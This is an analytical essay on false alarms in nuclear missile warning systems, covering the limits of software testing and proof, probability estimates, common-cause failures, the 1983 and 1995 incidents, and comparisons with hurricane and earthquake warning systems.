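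Then a machine with a faulty memory began dropping binary digits. Message 44, which is 101100 in binary, also went out as 40 (101000) and as 8 (001000). By the rule, 44 was newer than 40, 40 newer than 8, and 8 newer than 44, so the other machines kept replacing each message with the next and passing it on. Status messages had priority over ordinary traffic, so they left little capacity for anything else.

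The numbering rule had worked for years only because the conditions that make it fail had not yet occurred, as with the imagined program that mishandles 29 February. A warning system could contain a similar rule, and its operators would have no reason to suspect it.

### Why tests have the same gaps as designs

Military contracts typically required a test for every item in a system's specification, according to Borning. This is sensible, but tests written this way have the same gaps as the specification. If the Thule radar's specification did not list the moon as something to ignore, the radar could have passed every test without anyone checking whether it did.

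Simulations can also miss what their designers did not foresee. The Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles from its target in 1965 because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the sun. A simulator based on the same assumption would have shown the spacecraft landing on target.

Engineers cannot avoid the problem by testing everything, because there are too many cases. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 true-or-false conditions has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them at one a second would take about 35,000 years. A computer that ran a million tests a second would finish in 13 days, but with 20 more conditions it would need more than 36,000 years. Real programs depend on far more than 60 conditions, as well as on the order and timing of events.

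Testers can find some faults without trying every combination of conditions. If a fault appears whenever two particular conditions coincide, they only need to cover every pair, and nine well-chosen tests can do that for 40 conditions. About 200 tests can cover every group of four.

Designers have to know what conditions a warning system will face. A list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, describes an alarm on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have shown there was no missile were not operating, and the unit that normally told the operators about satellites was doing other work because of the crisis. The operators reported that a missile would land near Tampa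 at 9:02 a.m., and NORAD learned the alarm was false when nothing exploded.

A couple of hundred tests could have included this combination of four conditions, but only if somebody had put all four on the list of conditions to test. The moon would also have had to be on the list. Engineers could have run all 1.1 trillion combinations of 40 other conditions while the moon was below the horizon and found nothing wrong.

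Bracken thinks isolated accidents are easy to design against but compound ones are not, especially when they involve people, who can react in so many ways. His examples include the 1965 power failure in the north-eastern United States. Engineers redesigned the grid and repeatedly said such a blackout could not happen again, but New York had another in 1977.

### What a proof establishes

To prove a program correct without running it, someone writes its specification in a formal language and shows mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification allows. Borning wrote in 1987 that researchers had done this for simple compilers, but that proving programs as complex as those analysing satellite data in real time was "well beyond the state of the art".

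This practical obstacle is now much smaller. Verifying seL4, the operating system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. These libraries are not missile warning systems, but the effort required is no longer a convincing reason to assume that warning software must go without proof.

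Borning's deeper objection still stands, because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, agree. He therefore preferred the term "proof of relative consistency". If the specification for Thule had been "report a threat if an object rises through both fans in the Soviet sector", a program proven to meet it would have reported the moon as a threat.

The 2026 proofs also depend on what people chose to specify. For one library, Claude proved that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error, but only if the programs do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. The proof does not establish whether the programs do anything useful. These are reasonable limits, and stating them openly is one of the advantages of a proof.

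Designers can guard against some false alarms whose causes they have not foreseen, and Borning may have underrated this. If they can describe a missile well enough, they don't need a list of everything that is not a missile. The moon took 20 minutes to pass between the radar fans, far longer than any missile would. The Thule technician recalls that its angles and speeds did not match the computer's model of a threat. The computer predicted no impact, so NORAD's staff knew something was wrong before anyone had identified the moon.

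Another example occurred on 25 October 1962, when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at every base in the area. At one base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. They were already moving when an officer drove to the runway and stopped them. Nobody could have been expected to foresee the bear, but a single test of the Wisconsin alarm would have revealed the wiring fault.

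Like a less sensitive detector, a strict description of a missile could miss a real attack, such as one by a new kind of weapon. Wainstein and colleagues note that in the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested weapons that could enter orbit and approach from a direction BMEWS did not cover.

### How large is the unforeseen part?

A defender might answer that everything is exposed to unforeseen events, so if this objection rules out relying on warning systems, it seems to rule out relying on anything. We rely on bridges, aircraft and surgeons despite this risk. A policy of waiting out an attack also depends on communications that nobody has tried in a nuclear war.

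That answer is right about the bare objection. To be useful, the objection needs an estimate of how likely unforeseen events are, and whether they are more likely in warning systems than elsewhere. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this likelihood while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose that there have been N alarms, and that n₁ of them had a cause that appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next alarm will have a new cause is

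n₁ / N.

A past alarm would have been a surprise, if it had happened last, only if no other alarm had the same cause. This is true of n₁ of the N alarms, so if the next alarm is like the earlier ones, n₁/N is a fair estimate of the chance that it will be a surprise.

The table lists 12 American alarms between 1960 and 1980 that have a public explanation. Most come from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list. The October 1979 alarm comes from the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls*.

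| Date | Cause | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | The moon | The moon |
| November 1961 | An overheated motor at a relay station cut all lines to the radars | Lost communications |
| 26 October 1962 | American test missile launched from Florida | Harmless launch |
| 28 October 1962 | Test tape at Moorestown, with a satellite overhead | Test data |
| 28 October 1962 | Satellite seen by a new radar at Laredo, Texas | Object from space |
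| November 1965 | Faulty circuits in nuclear explosion detectors during a power failure | Faulty detector |
| October 1979 | Falling rocket body | Object from space |
| November 1979 | Simulated attack from software under test | Test data |
| March 1980 | Soviet training launch | Harmless launch |
| May and June 1980 (three alarms) | Failing computer chip | Failing chip |

Nine of the 12 alarms had a specific cause that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next alarm will have a new cause is 9/12, or 75 percent. If we use the wider groups, only the moon, the lost communications and the faulty detectors appear once, and the estimate falls to 25 percent.

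How to group alarms depends on the question. If the question is whether repairs prevent future alarms, two alarms belong together only if repairing the cause of the first would have prevented the second. Grouping by specific cause meets this criterion better. For instance, whatever changed at Moorestown after 1962 did not keep test data off NORAD's screens in 1979.

With only 12 alarms, either estimate could easily be wrong by 15 or 20 percentage points. Unforeseen failures are possible in any system, but the method can still estimate how common they are in a particular one. If a car maker had records of 10,000 brake failures and only 20 had a cause that appeared once, the chance that the next failure would have a new cause would be about 0.2 percent. On these figures, unforeseen failures make up a far larger share of failures in missile warning than in braking.

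The estimate does not predict how soon the next alarm will come. If engineers eliminated every cause after its first alarm, no cause could appear twice, and the formula would give 100 percent even if only one cause remained. The frequency has to be calculated from elapsed time. The table lists ten specific causes in about 20 years, or a new one every two years on average.

Secrecy can distort the result in either direction. The table leaves out the satellite alarms of 1961 because Ray does not say how many there were. If there were 20, and we group them with the Laredo satellite, the estimate falls from 75 percent to 8/32, or 25 percent. Five secret alarms, each with a new cause, would instead raise it to 14/17, or 82 percent. Repetitive alarms are probably the most likely to be missing, because writers choose striking incidents, so 75 percent is probably too high.

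But serious incidents have stayed secret too. The National Security Archive says that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis were virtually unknown for many years, and that it is still not known whether there were significant incidents later. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that people also kept quiet to avoid blame. The Soviet record is even less complete, so a similar estimate for the Soviet system would mean little.

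A new cause of false alarms is dangerous only if people fail to recognise the alarm as false in time. People recognised it in time for all ten causes in the table, each of which was new to them when it first appeared. This supports the defenders, because it shows that people can reject an alarm without having foreseen its cause, but ten cases are limited evidence. If people had a 26 percent chance of failing with each new cause, they would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20.

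Wright worries about causes of false alarms too rare to have appeared yet, which might baffle officers for longer than the known ones did. He also expects China to run into its own surprises as it builds a warning system. Some of these should be avoidable, since other countries' experience is partly public. In 1961, the Pentagon's research directorate warned that infrared satellites would have to distinguish missiles from clouds. Sunlight reflected from clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

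### Garwin's tenth of a second

A very small calculated probability can make a system look safe when the calculation covers only one way of failing. Borning's example comes from Richard Garwin's 1979 proposal that the United States be able to launch about 50 missiles as soon as satellites detected a massive attack. The missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight.

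Garwin calculated the chance of an accidental launch by multiplying the number of stray signals that might reach the missiles each year by the chance that each one would match the launch code. He expected less than one stray signal a year, from lightning or electrical noise. But even with 1,000 a minute and a single 20-digit code, he wrote, accidental launches would shorten the average human life by less than 0.1 seconds.

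The arithmetic is correct. A thousand signals a minute is about 526 million a year, and each has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching. The chance of an accidental launch is therefore about 5 in a trillion a year, or an average of one every 190 billion years.

Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading", because it left out many other things that could go wrong. Under Garwin's plan, the decision to launch would depend on infrared satellites alone, without radar confirmation of the attack. If the satellites falsely reported an attack, the president could send a valid code. Soviet radars would then detect 50 incoming missiles, and Soviet leaders could not know that the missiles were unarmed.

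Garwin was answering a question about stray signals and unauthorised launches. He did mention launches caused by false sensor data, and he wanted the missiles unarmed partly for that reason, but he didn't estimate the probability of such a launch. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 a year, stray signals would make up about one part in two million of the total risk, and a longer code would make almost no difference to safety.

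### When the analysis may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) generalised this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, which took the possible dangers of particle colliders as its main example. When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, that figure is the probability *if their analysis is sound*. The analysis might rest on a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out, or a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is

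P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose experts calculate the probability of a disaster as 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed analysis then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, to the total probability, which is a thousand times the figure the experts calculated. Making their calculation more precise would barely change the total, so they would do better to look for errors in it.

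Safety analyses do contain such errors. In 1979 five American nuclear reactors shut down after someone found a mistake in the program that predicted how they would withstand earthquakes. According to Borning, the program should have ignored the signs of the numbers it added, but it let positive and negative numbers cancel out, so 3 and −2 would add up to 1 instead of 5. Earlier statements about the reactors' safety had depended on that program. The reactors had not failed even though the analysis was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of how likely disaster is if the analysis is flawed.

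The last two numbers in the formula are hard to estimate, and a critic could choose pessimistic ones to undermine any reassuring result. An analysis can also exaggerate the danger. But when the calculated probability is 1 in a billion, only an error that understated the danger could make much difference.

Having a second team repeat the analysis helps only if that team might notice what the first one missed. Two teams working from the same BMEWS requirement could both have failed to account for the moon.

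The chance that an analysis is flawed matters more when the analysis has to support a stronger claim. If a flawed analysis would mean a 1 in 100 yearly risk of a mistaken launch, a 1 in 200 chance of a flaw contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. An analyst might accept that when the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, although it takes up half the limit. Careful reviewers might be able to keep flaws that rare. To support a claim of 1 in a billion on the same terms, they would have to ensure that only one such analysis in 20 million was flawed.

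## Second sensors and human judgement as safeguards

The defenders' best reply to doubts about the computers is that no computer error can cause a launch by itself. Before anyone fires, a second kind of sensor has to seem to confirm the attack, officers have to believe it, and a leader has to order retaliation. If each of these three checks failed to stop one false alarm in 100, and they failed independently, only one false alarm in a million would end in a launch.

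Second sensors have already proved useful. Forden, Podvig and Postol argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that American warning satellites have so far been most important for assuring leaders that nobody has launched missiles. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive attack while the raw satellite data showed no launches.

The figure of one in a million depends on the safeguards being independent and on the failure rate of each one. The public evidence on those failure rates is very uneven.

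### How many alarms each stage stopped

The fullest public counts of American alert conferences are in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who obtained the figures from NORAD.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
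| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Officers settled all but six of the 999 possible threats without calling a Threat Assessment Conference. The other six were settled at that stage, so no Missile Attack Conference took place. This is good evidence for the reliability of the duty officers, but thin evidence for that of everyone above them. A Threat Assessment Conference that failed to stop 39 percent of false alarms would still have a 5 percent chance of stopping all six. There is no American evidence about the president's decision.

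Conferences on possible threats became six times as common in seven years. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. NORAD stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s, so the trend since then is unknown.

These counts show how often people stopped an alarm, but not how often satellites and radars wrongly agreed, because officers could call a Threat Assessment Conference before a second sensor had confirmed anything. Marsh writes that in all six cases the sensor site reported no launch. That can't be true of the Soviet training launch of March 1980, which was real, but it fits the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. She thought that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process once the site had reported no launch.

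### The arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose that satellites and radars each produce ten serious false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the two systems are independent. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts less than ten minutes before or after it, which is a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps per year is

10 × 10 × 20/525,600 ≈ 0.0038,

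or about one in 260 years. A country that acted on either system alone would face 20 serious false alarms a year, about 5,000 times as many.

Marsh did a similar calculation with lower alarm rates. She assumed that all the sensors together would produce one serious false alarm a year, and calculated that a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first once in 19,467 years. The 27 minutes are the 30-minute flight of a land-based missile less the three minutes needed to launch a reply. If the president were willing to fire on the evidence of one sensor, there would be about one opportunity a year to do so by mistake.

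For missiles launched from a nearby submarine, she used a window of nine minutes, which by the same method gives one coincidence in 58,400 years. The calculated risk of error is therefore lowest for the attack that allows the least time to think, because a second false alarm has less time to occur. But by her own timeline, waiting for a second sensor to confirm a submarine attack leaves the president at most two and a half minutes to decide, and possibly none, so a president might well be tempted not to wait.

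These results assume that the satellite and radar alarms are independent. In the example with ten alarms a year, suppose that 1 percent of the satellite alarms have a cause that also triggers the radars. This produces 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 double alarms a year, or one every ten years. Even this slight dependence makes double alarms about 27 times as frequent as they would be if the alarms were independent.

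For shared causes to contribute no more than chance does, they would have to account for fewer than one satellite alarm in 2,600. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience would take about 7,900 satellite alarms without a single shared cause, or 790 years at ten alarms a year. Confidence that the sensors are independent therefore has to come from knowing how they work and what they have in common.

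The history of alarms also suggests that they cluster, whereas both calculations assume that they arrive at random. Of the 12 American alarms between 1960 and 1980 that have a public explanation, three came within three days during the Cuban missile crisis, and another three came within ten days in 1980 because of one failing chip.

### Browns Ferry and common causes

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The standard example is the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama on 22 March 1975. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged about 1,600 cables.

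One of the reactors had several emergency cooling systems, so that if one failed another could take over. But their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled all of them. Operators kept the reactor cool with pumps intended for other purposes. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate cooling systems would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, but that figure would have been irrelevant here because the failures had a common cause.

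In missile warning, the satellites and radars are separate, but they share much of the equipment and many of the sites that connect them to the people who decide. The chip that failed in 1980 was in a machine that sent out NORAD's combined results, so the number of sensors feeding it made no difference to its output. In November 1961, one overheated motor cut every line to the new radars. The 2011 American instruction that Hayes analyses includes a contingency plan for losing both main ground sites that process satellite warnings. He also recounts that burst water pipes caused major outages at Strategic Command's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011, and that the Missouri River flooded much of the surrounding base in 2019.

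Some shared causes are outside the equipment. If someone launches a harmless rocket, a satellite can correctly detect its flame and a radar can correctly track its body. Using two kinds of sensor protects well against detecting a missile that does not exist, but much less well against misjudging the purpose of a real one.

Engineers can also lose the independence between sensors when they try to improve performance. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree, though they stress that little is known about its actual rules. Chinese researchers are interested in merging the data from all sensors into a single assessment. This saves time and can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor. But an officer who sees only the merged assessment may be unable to tell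 whether two sensors agreed or one very strong signal outweighed the other.

### Safeguards that weaken in a crisis

Blair reported that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (about whether an attack was likely). Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence might already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (2013), which documents Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model, also cites Blair's finding that in a crisis NORAD would count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. This was a sensible precaution, because an enemy might have sabotaged the sensor, but it also meant that one sensor's failure could be counted as confirmation of another's false alarm.

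Human checks can weaken too. Under the 2011 instruction, operators who warn American forces overseas of regional missile attacks must normally take two separate actions to release a message, but the site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled a crisis in which both superpowers were ready to launch on warning. They concluded from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The danger in their model is an alarm that officers cannot resolve in the time available.

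A simplified version shows how such a high figure can arise. At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. Barrett and colleagues consider 3.5 minutes the most likely value for the average time officers take to resolve one. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with that average, the chance that a possible threat is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−w/3.5).

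| Time available | Chance that a given alarm outlasts it | Chance that at least one of 21 does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 7% |
| 12 minutes | 3% | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 18% | 98% |

These inputs differ from those Wallace and colleagues used, but they show how strongly the result depends on the time available. The model is weakest for the slowest alarms, because nobody outside NORAD knows how long they take to resolve and an exponential curve is only a guess. An unresolved alarm also does not necessarily lead to a launch. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if officers ran out of time, and for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm.

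In Barrett and colleagues' model, a leader decides whether to launch after an alarm, and the average estimated chance of a mistaken launch is 2 percent a year across calm and crisis periods. If they assume that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent. Crises therefore account for about half the risk, although the model's average values imply only about 14 hours of crisis a year. But they knew of no case in which a leader had received such a warning during a crisis, so the average 50 percent chance that a leader in a crisis would launch comes only from their starting assumption.

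### September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system had entered service nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, he reached this judgement because a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the new system's reliability was still in doubt.

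An investigation reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues explain that Soviet designers had tried to prevent this by choosing orbits from which the satellites would view American missile fields near the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would then appear against black space, away from sunlight reflected by clouds.

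In the usual account, Petrov was the last safeguard. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that he acted on a gut feeling, despite protocol, and may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Podvig accepts that Petrov judged correctly but doubts that his decision prevented a nuclear war. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly, and Podvig found no sign that anyone there considered acting on it. He thinks the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command and then, as Soviet procedure normally required, waited for nuclear explosions, which a false alarm could not produce.

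Podvig's account is more convincing than the usual one because it explains what would have had to happen next. But it rests on memoirs and interviews, and nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack. Three levels of command stood above him. If each missed one false alarm in ten, together they would miss one in 1,000 when judging independently, but one in ten if they all simply accepted the report from below. Waiting for explosions was a much better safeguard than another level of command because it did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the satellite data.

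That safeguard may no longer exist, because Russia's doctrines of 2020 and 2024 allow launch on warning. The 2024 text does not require the incoming attack to be nuclear. Podvig suspects the old procedure has largely survived, but he is sure that a move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

### The value of distrust

Podvig thinks the warning system's poor reliability helped to prevent disaster, because its operators knew about it and were slow to believe an alarm. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the main computer in training mode to demonstrate his equipment to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached every command centre up to the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979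 the system processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm started the retaliation procedure.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. This is impressive evidence that people can catch a machine's error, but it also raises doubt about whether the centres would obey a genuine order.

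Weather forecasters usually see such distrust as a danger. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, describes the long-standing fear that people who grow sceptical of warnings will expose themselves to greater harm. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* similarly argues that an enemy launching a nuclear attack could exploit officers' habit of looking for harmless explanations, for instance by persuading them that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite.

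A good operating record with an unreliable warning system may not carry over to a better one. Petrov's distrust of his equipment helped him, but if engineers remove most of the false alarms, officers will have good reason to trust those that remain.

### January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists and NASA launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. The Black Brant XII had four stages and was much larger than earlier rockets from the site. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, detected the rocket.

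The radar could measure little more than the rocket's height and speed, and Forden and colleagues show how closely these resembled the height and speed of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. Its fourth stage then climbed like a Trident's second stage, and its burned-out third stage followed at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The rocket also shed its nose cone at a similar height and speed to a Trident.

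Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, it crossed the route that missiles from silos in the American Midwest would take to Moscow. Russian officers could have suspected that a single Trident missile was about to set off nuclear explosions high above the Arctic to blind their radars just before the main attack.

The second sensor, a group of Russian satellites watching the American silos, showed no launches, which made a main attack from there very unlikely. The satellites could not see submarines launching missiles from the Atlantic or Pacific, so the lack of a detection was little evidence against a submarine attack. A sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an alarm only if it would have detected the attack in question. According to Forden and colleagues, the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

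Russian coverage then got worse. By 2000 the satellites could watch the American silos for at most 17 hours a day, and Russia had lost an important radar site in Latvia. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) reports that Russia still could not reliably check a warning with both satellites and radar. American coverage is much better, but the 2011 instruction rates a type of sensor "green" if it covers 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come. Satellites and radars could therefore both be green while their coverage overlaps in as little as half of that area.

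Accounts of what happened in Moscow differ. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", one of the terminals that connect Russia's leaders in an emergency. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm and deciding not to retaliate. Podvig, who co-wrote that article, now disagrees. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. A Russian news agency had also reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region. It withdrew the story within about an hour.

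This dispute affects the risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues had only one historical case of a leader deciding whether to fire after a warning in calm times, and it was this one. Because Yeltsin did not fire, their method gives an average launch probability of 1 in 3. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced that decision, they have no cases, and the same method gives 1 in 2.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, so a telephone call might have been more useful than another satellite.

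### Safety or luck?

After the 1995 alarm, some Western analysts said it showed a possible failure of the Russian system, while Russian experts said it proved the system worked. Scholars disagree in the same way about the whole record. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental war. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, estimates that the chance of nuclear war from all causes over 66 years was above 50 percent.

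Lundgren's estimate requires less luck than it may seem to. A 50 percent chance over 66 years is about 1 percent a year, and the record is too short to confirm or rule out that rate.

Individual alarms can be more informative, because each one shows which safeguards failed and which held. In November 1979 the satellites and radar sites correctly showed no attack when the displays were wrong. In 1983 one officer corrected a computer's error, and several other safeguards remained. The false alarm from Moorestown in October 1962 was worse, because every check before the predicted impact failed, and NORAD learned that no missile was coming only when nothing exploded near Tampa. The only remaining safeguard was that nobody was likely to start a nuclear war over one missile.

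Experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and colleagues have shown that people do not naturally judge near misses this way. In one, participants rated a manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible fault, because time was short. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that the craft had been lost, and others that the fault had occurred but had done no harm, purely because of the position of the sun. The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

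In another experiment, researchers asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover on a day with a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm. Such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half of them that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75 percent of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

The rover's survival through three earlier storms is some evidence, though weak, that the stated risk is too high. A rover with a 40 percent chance of failure in each storm would survive all three only 22 percent of the time. This evidence hardly justifies such a large change in behaviour.

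In later work on hurricanes, the same researchers found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who heard only that a storm had spared a house tended to take fewer precautions, while those who also heard about damage that had nearly happened, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car, tended to take more. Norway seems to have reacted like the second group after the alarm of 1995. Its rocket had harmed nobody, but Norway changed its procedures for announcing launches.

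## Warning and driving systems with frequent, checkable outcomes

Hurricane forecasters, earthquake warning centres and operators of driverless cars also depend on automated systems whose errors can kill. But they encounter the events their systems are built to handle far more often than missile warning crews do, and they soon learn whether the system was right. These fields are therefore the best examples for the argument that operating experience can validate an automated system.

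### Scoring every hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, specialists reconstruct what each storm did and measure the error in every forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, report that the 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours.

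A small average error might only mean that the storms were easy to predict. The center therefore also runs a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the state of the atmosphere. It then calculates

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

If the simple model misses by 200 miles and the official forecast by 60, the skill is 70 percent. In 2025, the skill of the position forecasts ranged from 52 percent at 12 hours ahead to 72 percent at two days ahead. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page lists individual forecast errors back to 1970, so outsiders can check them. Errors in the one-to-three-day forecasts have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades.

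The center also has annual accuracy targets, and in 2025 it missed both of those for the Atlantic. Its two-day position forecasts were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, against a target of 52, and its two-day wind forecasts by 13.7 knots, against a target of 10. This is validation in the full sense because there was a stated level of accuracy and enough evidence to tell whether the forecasts met it.

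Routine scoring also let forecasters judge a new kind of system quickly. Conventional models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model looks for patterns in historical records (Michigan Public, 2025). According to the National Weather Service, the center and its partners tested such models thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. The center's own forecasts were a strong benchmark. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that they set accuracy records at every forecast time in 2024. In 2025 DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the center's position forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific.

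The model did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September it had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center and every other publicly available model. Two such seasons are good evidence that the model predicts paths better on average, whether or not anyone can explain how.

There are fewer independent trials here than forecasts. The 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 covered only 13 storms, and one mistaken assumption about a storm can spoil dozens of forecasts in a row. The main American weather model, which engineers have updated since its creation in the early 1980s, kept predicting that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea, but the storm hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. A hurricane specialist quoted by Gizmodo put the model's average five-day error for Melissa at more than 500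 miles.

The hardest cases are storms whose winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. There were 23 such episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, and the center still calls them one of its biggest challenges. To score these forecasts it uses the critical success index, which is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

The index ignores occasions when forecasters correctly predicted that nothing unusual would happen, because these are so common that counting them would hide the errors. For missile warning, there have been no attacks and therefore no hits or misses, so the index is zero divided by the number of false alarms. It would be zero whether the system could detect every attack or none.

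### Earthquake alerts that nobody needed

An earthquake warning system has even less time to act than a president does. Sensors near the epicentre detect the first, faster waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's position and size, and phones sound an alarm seconds before the strong shaking arrives. Nobody has time to check the estimate before the alarm sounds.

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the West Coast, began statewide public alerts in California in October 2019. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares its results up to September 2023 with the official earthquake catalogue. The system had reported 95 events of magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. Seven reports counted as false because no catalogued earthquake was close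 enough in place and time, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had located badly. Another three earthquakes counted as missed because their estimated positions were more than 100 kilometres out, and the system produced no result for four others.

Marty's *CEEWS*, a Berkeley Seismology Lab presentation, gives a slightly longer record for California alone. Between October 2019 and August 2024, ShakeAlert issued 106 true alerts and 3 false ones, and missed 8 earthquakes. Thus 97 percent of its alerts were true, and it caught 93 percent of the earthquakes it should have. By the 95 percent convention used for quiet years, three false alerts in 109 are enough to rule out a long-run false-alert share above about 7 percent, and collecting that evidence took less than five years. In June 2026, CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1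 million people* reported another alert for a real earthquake.

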